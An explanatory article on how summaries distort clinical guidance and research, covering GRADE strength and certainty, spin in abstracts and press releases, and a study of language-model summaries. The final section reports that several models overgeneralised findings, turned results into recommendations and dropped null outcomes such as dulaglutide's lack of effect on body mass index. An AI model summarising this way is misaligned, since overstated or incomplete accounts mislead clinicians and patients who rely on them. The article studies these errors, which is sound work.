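# Spin and Reversed Recommendations in AI Summaries of Authoritative Guidance

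## What a recommendation says and what a faithful summary must keep

Guidance is written advice from a recognised body, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), a national health institute or a society of specialists. It may cover who should get a drug, who should go for screening, or what to eat. Guideline documents are long, so most people learn about their contents second-hand, through a leaflet, a news story, a colleague's notes or, increasingly, a summary by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

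Some mistakes in a summary of guidance change what the reader does. The summary can make the advice firmer than the issuing body intended, drop a condition, or turn advice against a treatment into advice for it. People made such errors long before language models existed, and medical researchers study a related habit called "spin", meaning reporting that makes findings look more favourable than they are. Judging any summary, human or machine, first requires knowing what the original recommendation contains.

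### The parts of a recommendation

The recommendation below is invented, and so is drug D.

> For adults over 65 without kidney disease, we suggest not using drug D routinely (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence). It may be considered after specialist review if first-line treatment has failed.

The action is routine use of drug D, and the direction (also called polarity) is against it. "We suggest" and "conditional" both indicate strength, which is how firmly the issuing body recommends its chosen course. "Low-certainty evidence" describes how confident the body is in the research findings, which is separate from strength. The population is adults over 65 without kidney disease. The second sentence adds an exception that requires both failure of first-line treatment and review by a specialist. The identity of "we" and the date appear only on the guideline's cover.

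Real guidance has the same parts, but they are less conveniently arranged. WHO's *Use of non-sugar sweeteners* (2023) closely resembles the drug D example because both give conditional advice against something, based on weak evidence, and exclude a group.

| Part | Drug D (invented) | WHO on sweeteners |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Routine use of drug D | Use of sweeteners such as aspartame or stevia to control weight or reduce the risk of noncommunicable diseases |
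| Direction | Against | Against |
| Strength | Conditional | Conditional |
| Certainty of evidence | Low | Low overall |
| Population | Adults over 65 without kidney disease | Everyone, including children and pregnant women, except people who already have diabetes |
| Conditions and exceptions | Possible after specialist review if first-line treatment has failed | Does not cover medicines or hygiene products that contain sweeteners |
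| Issuing body and date | Not in the text | WHO, 2023 |

WHO's recommendation is one sentence long and does not mention diabetes. The exception for people with diabetes appears in the paragraph on scope and again in the remarks, so a summariser who copies the recommendation word for word still omits it. WHO had put the management of diabetes outside the guideline's scope, and its reviewers excluded studies conducted only in people with the disease. The exception therefore means that WHO reached no view on sweeteners for these people, not that it approved sweeteners for them. Similarly, the words "without kidney disease" in the Drug D example leave open what people with kidney disease should do.

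*A Reporting Tool for Practice Guidelines in Health Care* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists 22 items that a guideline should report, including its year, its target population, any subgroups that need separate advice, the setting, and the strength and certainty behind each recommendation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) used similar details to test language models in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and recorded the institute, date, strength, level of evidence, context, action and goal of each. They then showed eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, conversations that involved a recommendation. Depending on the model, the models identified the content of 71 to 90% of the recommendations but gave the right guideline title for only 4 to 30%. This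 suggests that the issuing body and date are easy to lose, at least when a model works from memory. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a newer edition has replaced the advice.

### How GRADE separates strength from certainty

Many bodies express the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of the evidence behind it using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an informal group of health researchers began developing in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use it.

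The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) defines four grades of certainty in evidence. "High" means the guideline panel is very confident that the true effect of a treatment lies close to the estimate from the studies. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate, "low" means it may be substantially different, and "very low" means it probably is substantially different. The panel rates each outcome separately, since the evidence on strokes may be better than the evidence on quality of life. It starts from the type of study, ranking randomised trials above observational studies. It can then lower the grade for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that some results went unpublished, or raise it on a few grounds, such as a very large effect.

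A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the good effects outweigh the bad, or the reverse, across the patients it has in mind. That judgement depends on the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, cost, and how much patients differ in what they want. According to the handbook, most people in the situation would want a strongly recommended course and only a small proportion would not, so a health service can adopt it as policy and measure doctors by it. When the recommendation is weak, or "conditional" as most bodies now prefer to call it, a majority would still want the suggested course but many would not, so the doctor has to help each patient decide. On this reading, the drug D panel expects most informed patients over 65 to decline the drug and a good many to reasonably choose it.

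The direction of a GRADE recommendation is either for or against. A panel can also restrict a treatment to research, or decline to recommend anything because the evidence is too limited or the trade-offs are too closely balanced. The *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm* marks the lack of a recommendation with the set phrase "We cannot make a recommendation for or against", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a recommendation against.

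Recommendations like the one on Drug D are common. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, a systematic review, compares guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine with guidelines that use GRADE. It tabulates 864 recommendations from the guidelines that use GRADE. Of these, 191 advise against something, and 144 (one in six of the 864) are conditional, negative and supported by evidence of low or very low certainty.

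The strength of a recommendation depends largely on its verb. Schünemann and colleagues propose "we recommend" for strong advice and "we suggest" for weak. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* uses "clinicians should" and "clinicians can consider". NICE, the body that writes national guidelines for England, signals a strong recommendation with "offer", as the *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* explains. In everyday English, "recommend" and "suggest" are near-synonyms, and "offer" sounds milder than either. Anyone who rewords guidance to make it easier to read can accidentally strengthen or weaken it by choosing an apparent synonym.

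### Strong advice on weak evidence

A recommendation's strength often matches the certainty of its evidence, but not always. The handbook gives the example of antibiotics for sepsis. No randomised trial has compared giving them quickly with giving them later, and the evidence is observational and of low quality. Panels would still very likely recommend speed strongly, because the benefits of antibiotics so clearly outweigh the downsides for most patients. The opposite case is long-term warfarin after a first unexplained clot in a deep vein. High-quality trials show that the drug prevents further clots but causes more bleeding. Patients differ in how they weigh these effects, so the handbook advises a weak recommendation despite the excellent evidence.

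GRADE's developers want strong recommendations based on weak evidence to be rare. The GRADE handbook lists five situations that can justify one. In one, the illness is life-threatening and weak evidence suggests a benefit. In another, a measure has doubtful benefit and well-established harm or high cost, so a panel can strongly recommend against it. Head-to-toe scanning for cancer is an example. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that recommendations should be conditional when certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

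Guidelines are looser in practice. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) reviewed American guidelines on heart disease and cancer, whose publishers use their own grading systems. Of the 908 recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence, 354 were strong. Two reviewers checked each of the 354 against GRADE's five situations, and only 66 fitted one of them.

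A summariser must therefore report both labels and keep them separate. It must not turn "strong recommendation" into "strong evidence", soften the advice on sepsis because certainty is low, or silently correct the other 288. If a panel was firmer than its evidence allowed, a summary that repeats the firmness passes on an inherited distortion, one already in the source, whereas firmness that the summariser adds is an introduced distortion. The two need different remedies, and a study of summaries that does not distinguish them will attribute distortions to the wrong party.

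### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished faithfulness from factual correctness in machine summaries of news. They count a summary as "hallucinated" if any part of it is unsupported by the source document, and they judge separately whether the unsupported material is correct. In one of their examples, a model summarized an article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London and added the year of the election, "2016". The year was correct but unfaithful, because the article did not give it.

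Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they made for a better summary. That seems reasonable for a news story, but a reader of guidance wants to know what a particular body advised. Suppose a newer guideline has dropped the advice against drug D, and a model that picked this up in training writes the newer advice into its summary of the old document. The summary may give better medical advice, but it attributes to the panel something the panel never wrote. A summary can also be faithful but wrong, if it accurately reports an outdated guideline. A careful summariser reports what the document advises and mentions the newer edition separately.

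Language models are not specifically designed to preserve this distinction. A model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the source and the words so far to compute how probable each possible next token is, then picks one, usually from the more likely candidates. Training on large amounts of text sets those probabilities. The summarisers that Maynez and colleagues examined were trained to match reference summaries word by word. This does not necessarily reward faithfulness, because a sentence with "should" in place of "might" is still nearly all correct. Developers of current models add preference training, which adjusts the model towards outputs that human or model judges rate higher. This pushes the model towards faithfulness if the judges check each summary against its source, but may push it the other way if they mostly respond to clear, confident prose.

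### Three ways to get drug D wrong

Here is an overstated summary: "Guidelines strongly advise against drug D for adults over 65 without kidney disease, although a specialist may consider it if first-line treatment has failed." It keeps the direction, the population and the exception, but it changes "suggest" to "strongly advise" and omits both the low certainty and the word "routinely". A doctor who relies on this version will treat the matter as settled and skip the conversation that a conditional recommendation calls for. A 70-year-old who would have accepted the drug's risks never hears that there was a choice, and a hospital might start to count every prescription as a lapse. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, an analysis based on four European colorectal guidelines, starts from the concern that a model's answer can agree with a guideline and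 still present a weak recommendation as definitive advice.

Suppose a summary leaves out the exception: "For adults over 65 without kidney disease, the guideline suggests not using drug D routinely (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence)." This harms the patient whose first-line treatment has already failed. The family doctor sees no further option and makes no referral, so the patient stays on a treatment that does not work. Yet the source supports every word of the summary and even entails it, meaning that if the source is true, the summary must be true too. A check that looks only for unsupported words, as the definition of hallucination by Maynez and colleagues does, would pass it. A faithful summary of guidance must therefore also keep any condition, exception, warning or statement of uncertainty whose loss would change what the reader should do. It can safely leave out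 details that would not, such as the panel's voting procedure.

The reversed summary differs only slightly from the original: "For adults over 65 without kidney disease, we suggest using drug D routinely (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence), with specialist review if first-line treatment has failed." A doctor who follows it will routinely prescribe the drug to patients for whom the panel advised against routine use. The labels in brackets are still correct, and they make the sentence look careful. Shorthand codes would not expose the error either. In one scheme that Schünemann and colleagues describe, a number gives the strength and a letter the certainty, and "2" stands for a weak recommendation in either direction. The recommendation on drug D would therefore be coded 2C both before and after the reversal.

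## Spin in human research reports, press releases and news

Most studies of spin examine reports of medical research, not guidance. They are still the best human comparison for a model's summary, because a research report usually opens with the researchers' own summary, the abstract, which a rater can check against the full report. A press officer may then condense the paper into a press release, and journalists may turn the release into news. Each step can introduce new errors or repeat earlier ones.

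### A definition that ignores motive

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) was the first systematic count of spin in published articles. It covered only trials whose primary outcome was statistically nonsignificant. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison, and its primary outcome is usually the one result that should settle whether the treatment works. A difference between the groups is statistically nonsignificant if a difference at least that large would appear in 5% or more of trials of a treatment with no effect. A trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome has not shown that the treatment works, but it also has not shown that the treatment is useless or as good as the comparison.

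They defined spin as reporting strategies that, "whatever their motive", present the treatment as beneficial despite such a result or distract the reader from it. *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) lists four possible origins of spin: ignorance of scientific standards, young researchers' imitation of what others do, unconscious prejudice, and a deliberate wish to influence readers. A rater who has only the paper cannot tell these apart but can see whether the conclusion fits the primary outcome, so leaving motive out of the definition makes spin measurable.

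The motive behind spin is rarely known. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 studies of spin, including one on the marketing of the drug gabapentin for unapproved uses. The investigators in that study had internal company documents, some of which openly described how to spin the findings. Unintentional spin misleads readers as much as deliberate spin does. Because the definition doesn't depend on the writer's motive, raters can apply it to a language model's summary without first settling whether a model has motives.

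The definition excludes reports that understate a benefit or exaggerate a harm, and Yavchitz and colleagues also left these out. The reversed summary of drug D would count as spin because it turned advice against the drug into advice for it. The definition would not cover the opposite reversal for a useful drug, although that could harm just as many patients.

### How often researchers spin their own results

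Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. Two readers assessed each of these with a standard form and found spin in 13 titles (18%), in the results section of 27 abstracts (38%) and in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%). Overall, 49 abstracts (68%) and 44 main texts (61%) of the 72 reports contained spin, according to Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013), who later used the same method in *“Spin” in wound care research*.

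The techniques are fairly standard. Some authors report that patients on the new treatment improved during the trial, which is weak evidence that the treatment works if the comparison group improved too. Some emphasize a secondary outcome or a subgroup where the result happened to be significant. Others claim that two treatments are equally good because the trial found no significant difference between them. According to Chiu and colleagues, several studies of trials with nonsignificant results found this last technique to be the most common.

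Lockyer and colleagues also show that abstracts can omit nonsignificant results reported in the main text. They examined 43 trials of treatments for foot, leg and pressure ulcers that did not specify a primary outcome, which leaves authors free to pick the best result afterwards. At least one nonsignificant result appeared in 74% of the main texts but only 28% of the abstracts, and 86% of the abstracts claimed that the treatment helped. Length explains part of this difference, since the median main text reported nine outcomes and the median abstract three. But the authors knew every result when they chose which to include, and the ones they kept were mostly favourable.

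Chiu and colleagues collected such counts for many kinds of research. In an observational study, researchers follow people without assigning a treatment. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis pools their numbers.

| Type of study | Abstracts with spin, median (range) | Main texts with spin, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 57% (10–84%) | 57% (19–100%) |
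| Randomised trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome | 61% (40–68%) | 60% (36–71%) |
| Non-randomised trials | 65% (46–84%) | 84% (82–86%) |
| Observational studies | 31% (24–39%) | 86% (one measurement) |
| Studies of diagnostic tests | No data | 44% (31–57%) |
| Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | No data | 26% (24–28%) |

The ranges are wide partly because investigators counted different things. The 100% figure comes from ten trials of implantable heart defibrillators, where a single rhetorical flourish was enough to count a paper as spin. The lowest figure, about 10%, comes from lung cancer trials, where investigators counted only abstracts whose conclusions disagreed with the results. In observational research, spin often means claiming causation when the study shows only a correlation. In one sample of 128 abstracts on non-randomised studies, 53% used causal wording such as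 "X increases Y".

Boutron and colleagues devised a scale for the severity of spin in conclusions. Spin is "high" when the authors do not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, express no uncertainty and call for no further trials. A conclusion can also be rated high if it recommends the treatment for clinical use. Across the eight studies that used the scale, Chiu and colleagues found high spin in 141 of 474 abstract conclusions (30%) and in 75 of 346 main-text conclusions (22%). Lockyer and colleagues found a wider gap in a small sample of wound trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, with high spin in 22% of abstract conclusions and 11% of main-text conclusions, because authors were more willing to acknowledge the nonsignificant outcome in the main text. High spin is therefore more common in the abstract, which busy readers rely on, and a language model that sees only the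 abstract will inherit it.

The evidence that industry funding contributes to spin is weak. Chiu and colleagues pooled studies that compared industry-funded research with other research and could not reach a firm conclusion, possibly because the studies differed so much.

More recent counts suggest that the problem persists. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* covers 59 nonsignificant trials that the field's five leading journals published in 2019 and 2020, and 31 of them (53%) contained spin. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%).

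The highest recent figure comes from Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, which examined 160 trials of devices such as robotic exoskeletons. Tier and colleagues included trials whatever their results and used a broader checklist, so the 97% does not mean that spin has grown by half since 2006. Their checklist counts an abstract as spun if it fails to mention adverse events, as 90% did. A more comparable item, enthusiastic interpretation of nonsignificant primary outcomes, appeared in 77%. Only 23% recommended a treatment that had no clinically important effect on the primary outcome, which Tier and colleagues attribute to how few abstracts made any recommendation.

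### Three families of spin

Yavchitz and colleagues built the most detailed classification of spin in systematic reviews, which guideline panels often rely on. They drew on the methodological literature and their own discussions to identify 39 types of spin, 21 of which can occur in a title or abstract, and sorted them into three categories.

*Misleading reporting* is an incomplete or inadequate account of the methods, the results or other important information. Yavchitz and colleagues cite a 2014 review of 36 trials. Its abstract did not mention that only eight of them were used to analyze the primary outcome, so a reader would think the main finding was based on all 36.

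*Misleading interpretation* means interpreting results in a way they do not support. One review compared albumin, a blood protein, with salt-based fluids for seriously ill patients and concluded that "albumin is a safe treatment". In the pooled trials, the risk of death was 11% higher with albumin, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 5% lower to 28% higher. For patients with burns, the estimate was 76% higher, with an interval from 9% lower to 178% higher. These estimates are far too uncertain to show that albumin is safe, though they do not prove that it increases the risk of death.

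*Inappropriate extrapolation* means applying a finding to a treatment, outcome or group of people that the research did not cover. One review of biologics, a class of drugs, for psoriasis drew a conclusion about a single drug. Other authors infer improvement in the disease as a whole from a laboratory measurement, or apply results from the patients studied to a different population.

These families match the errors in summaries of guidance fairly well. Misleading reporting includes omission, inappropriate extrapolation includes overgeneralisation, and misleading interpretation includes claims that are firmer than the evidence allows. Polarity reversal has no type of its own. The closest type is failing to state the direction of an effect when it favours the comparison treatment. A typical reader will probably then guess that the new treatment did better.

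### Why unsupported recommendations ranked first

Yavchitz and colleagues invited 476 members of the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews, to rank by severity the 21 types of spin that can occur in abstracts. Each participant sorted the types into seven bins, from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe). Across the 122 usable responses, recommendations for clinical practice that the findings do not support ranked as most severe, with a mean score of 1.83. Titles that claim an unsupported benefit came second (1.43), and selective reporting of favourable outcomes came third (0.75).

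Nobody asked the raters for their reasons, but the task suggests one. "Severe" meant likely to distort a reader's interpretation, and the abstract's conclusion is the part that readers most easily remember. If it claims only that a drug reduces pain, a doctor still has to weigh that relief against side effects, cost and what the patient wants, but if it tells doctors to use the drug, someone appears to have done that weighing already. Guideline panels do this before they recommend anything. An unsupported recommendation in a review takes the same form, but there may have been no such weighing behind it.

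The ranking is a survey of opinion, and only 26% of those invited took part. Respondents judged types of spin in the abstract rather than in real reviews, where the same type can be more or less serious. Yavchitz and colleagues point out that hiding a drug's effects on the heart seems worse than leaving out nausea. The order may also not apply to guidance. Extrapolation to a different population or setting ranked only 15th, but a summary that extended advice on a drug to people with kidney disease could do more harm than an overenthusiastic title.

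### What spin does to readers

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin changes what experts believe. They took 30 abstracts of published cancer trials, all with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one without the spin. Other researchers have since shown such pairs of abstracts, each describing the same trial, to language models. Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. All the clinicians had research experience, having published trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed French national grant applications. None knew what the study was testing.

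The main question was how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the mean rating was 3.6 among readers of the spun abstracts and 2.9 among readers of the other abstracts. The difference was 0.71 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimate. Both groups were sceptical of the treatment, though readers of the spun abstracts were slightly less so.

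The same readers rated trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous, at 4.5 against 5.1. (The published confidence interval for this difference, −1.13 to 0.05, includes zero and does not fit the reported P value of 0.034, so it is probably missing a minus sign.) The readers may have sensed something wrong, or the rewritten abstracts may have described the trials better, since spin in the originals included failing to identify the primary outcome and reporting it incompletely. Either way, readers of the spun version still had a higher opinion of the treatment. They were also more interested in seeing the full article, by 0.77 points. Tier and colleagues, who specialize in spin, mistakenly cite this study as finding that spin made the methods look more rigorous.

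Patients appear easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron and colleagues gave patients and caregivers news stories about drug research, written with or without spin. Spin raised their mean rating of the treatment's benefit by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for large randomised trials, where the mean was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. These effects are much larger than those in the cancer trial, although the materials and questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Patients seldom see the paper itself, so it matters where the spin in news stories comes from.

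### From the abstract to the news

*Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) matched 70 press releases about randomised trials from EurekAlert!, a public database, with the trials' papers and, for 41 of the trials, a news story. Pairs of raters found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the press releases, though they agreed only moderately on individual cases.

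Spin in the abstract's conclusion was the best predictor of spin in the press release. Of the 28 press releases for abstracts with spin in the conclusion, 26 (93%) had spin too, compared with 7 of the other 42 (17%). It made no difference whether a press officer wrote the release or a company funded the trial. Among the 41 trials with news coverage, 21 stories had spin, and 19 of those followed a press release with spin. Only four stories had spin that was missing from the abstract, and in three of those cases it was already in the press release.

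Yavchitz and colleagues also measured how the press releases affected readers' judgement. Separate pairs of assessors read either the full paper or the press release and decided whether patients should get the treatment. From the papers they judged 38 treatments beneficial, 18 neutral and 14 not beneficial. From the releases they judged 55 beneficial, 2 neutral and 13 not beneficial. The neutral judgements almost disappeared, so "we do not know" seems to be the message most easily lost when a text is condensed. Summaries of guidance could lose it in the same way when a panel withholds a recommendation for lack of evidence.

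In a larger study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 related news stories. They looked for three kinds of overstatement: more direct advice than the paper gave, stronger causal claims about correlational research, and claims about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale that places "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

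Sumner and colleagues used the paper as the baseline, so they measured the distortion that the press release introduced but not any it inherited from the paper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

| Overstatement | Study | Press releases that overstated | News that overstated, after an overstated release | News that overstated, after other releases |
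|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Sumner and colleagues | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | Bratton and colleagues | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | Sumner and colleagues | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | Bratton and colleagues | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | Sumner and colleagues | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | Bratton and colleagues | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims were nearly identical. For animal research, overstated releases were still far more likely than others to lead to overstated news, but fewer releases were overstated, possibly because British universities had meanwhile agreed to be more open about their animal research. For advice, the category closest to guidance, the link between releases and news disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the measure was at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible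 press officer may add that people should not eat too much of it. The coding scheme counts this as exaggerated advice because the paper contained none, although the scheme was meant to catch advice to eat *more* chocolate. Wording can also legitimately change between a paper written for doctors and a newspaper article written for patients. Anyone who measures whether a model has strengthened a recommendation for lay readers will have the same difficulty telling legitimate changes from exaggeration.

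### What was there before journalists wrote anything

Much of the distortion in health news starts with the researchers. In the trials that Yavchitz and colleagues traced, when the news contained spin, the paper's abstract nearly always did too. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, examined 168 peer-reviewed papers based on correlational evidence and found that about 40% already made causal claims. A journalist who repeated one of these claims word for word would still be overstating the evidence.

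Press releases can add further spin. A rough calculation from Sumner and colleagues' figures suggests that about 70% of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a release with the same fault, as did about 85% of those that overextended animal research to humans. Researchers usually help write their university's releases, so press officers are not solely to blame. Even when the release was sound, journalists overstated a causal claim in 16 to 18% of stories and overextended animal research in about 10% (last column of the table). For exaggerated advice, the two studies disagree too much to show how much came from press releases and how much from journalists.

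This evidence is mostly correlational too. Some papers may be tempting to exaggerate, so the press release and the news story could both exaggerate them even if the journalist copied nothing from the release. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because journalists under time pressure are known to reuse text from releases, but ruling it out takes an experiment.

### Whether caution costs coverage

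In 2014, Sumner and colleagues found no clear sign that cautious press releases put journalists off, although researchers and press officers often assume they do. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results were similar for releases that exaggerated advice or overextended animal research to humans, and the replication also found similar results.

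In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) added 534 press releases from leading journals, including the *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*. The journals exaggerated less often than the universities had, overstating advice in 23% of releases and causal claims in 21%. Only 34% of the journal releases with exaggerated advice got news coverage, compared with 53% of the others.

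The combined set of 996 releases and 1,250 stories was large enough to study caveats, such as a warning that a study cannot establish cause and effect. Only about 15% of releases had one. Releases with a caveat were no less likely to make the news, and the odds that a story included a caveat were more than nine times higher if the release had one.

However, Bratton and colleagues (2019) cite a Dutch study of 129 university press releases in which the exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. The confidence interval, 1.02 to 2.04, only just excludes no effect. Exaggeration may therefore increase coverage somewhat in some places, but the British data make a large effect unlikely.

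Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) reported the experiment in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health-related releases shortly before publication, and they randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they proposed changes to the headline and main claims to fit the evidence. For the second, they proposed a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. For the third, they proposed both. For the fourth, the control group, they suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". They then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group a release belonged to.

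To fit claims to the evidence, Adams and colleagues suggested cautious words such as "may" or "linked to" for correlational studies, but left or inserted plain causal claims for experiments.

The effect was small when the researchers compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had proposed changes to the claims and in 52% when they had not. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Statements about causality were not significantly more common either (15% against 10%).

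The comparison was a weak test, however, because the groups ended up so similar. Press offices rejected 24 of the 59 proposed changes to claims and 45 of the 111 proposed statements, and many releases in the control group already used careful language. When Adams and colleagues grouped releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-aligned release and 32% after a poorly aligned one. A statement about causality appeared in 20% of stories when the release included one and in none when it did not. These differences are much larger, but the releases were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other features of the releases may explain part of them.

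The trial showed little sign that proposing these edits reduced news coverage. Press releases with proposed changes to their claims reached the news as often as those without (55% in both cases), and releases with a proposed statement did so almost as often as those without one (53% against 56%).

Press offices can also change their practices without an experiment. Bratton and colleagues (2020) compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original study by Sumner and colleagues had attracted wide attention. Among releases about papers that did not themselves make causal claims, the share that overstated a correlation fell from 28% to 13%. Bratton and colleagues do not attribute the fall to the study, because the rate in 2011 was about 19% and the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

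The news improved less, from 30 to 20%, and the change was not statistically significant. Arithmetic explains why a large improvement in press releases produces a smaller one in the news. Bratton and colleagues assume that about 70% of stories overstate after an overstated release and about 15% after a sound one:

- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

On the same assumptions, if every press release were sound, about 15% of stories would still overstate the finding.

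## Conclusions that become broader in model summaries

Anyone can now paste a paper into a language model and get the kind of summary that press officers and journalists write. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether the conclusions of research papers become broader when models summarize them. One of the errors they looked for turns a research finding into guidance, though they did not study summaries of guidance itself.

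### Three ways to broaden a finding

Suppose a trial reported that 60% of the participants over 65 who took drug D had less pain after 12 weeks, compared with 45% of those who took a placebo. A summary could turn this into "Drug D relieves pain in older adults." This is a generic, a claim about a whole category with no quantifier, so it is unclear whether it means some, most or all older adults. In the trial, 40% of those who took the drug did not have less pain, and many of the others would probably have improved on the placebo.

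A summary could also keep the numbers but report them in the present tense: "60% of people over 65 who take drug D have less pain after 12 weeks." This turns a description of the people in one trial into a prediction about people outside it. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary that turns a past-tense result into a generic also makes this change.

The change that matters most for guidance is when a summary turns a description into a recommendation, such as "Older adults with pain should take drug D." The trial measured pain. A guideline panel that also weighed harm, cost and patients' wishes could still suggest not using drug D routinely, and the summary would then contradict the guideline. In a survey by Yavchitz and colleagues, Cochrane members ranked unsupported recommendations as the most severe type of spin.

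Real cases are less clear-cut. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an abstract whose authors said their results supported the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for such patients, which is only slightly firmer. Another abstract described a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries as safe and feasible. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", and the coders counted this as a move towards recommendation although it contains no "should".

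One trial tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Its abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but did not affect body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses, the duration and the lack of effect on body mass index.

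### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 recent abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and some also produced 600 summaries of full medical articles. Two experts coded each text as "generalised" if it contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding conclusion. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and mostly agreed.

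The coders found a generalised conclusion in 108 of the 200 original abstracts (54%), made up of 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from other journals. A summary counts as newly generalised only if the original abstract was not already generalised, so most of the abstracts that could yield such a summary were medical. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked simply to summarise, the number of generalised texts was 33 higher among its summaries than among the originals, and the medical half accounted for 30 of that increase.

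The table shows the share of medical summaries with a generalised conclusion. The share for the original abstracts was 20%. Only some models received the "accuracy prompt", an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. "API" means the researchers used the model through a programming interface, where they could fix its settings.

| Model | Access | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
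| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | API | 51% | – |
| Claude 2 | API | 19% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | Website | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Website | 41% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | API | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Website | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Website | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | Website | 46% | 87% |

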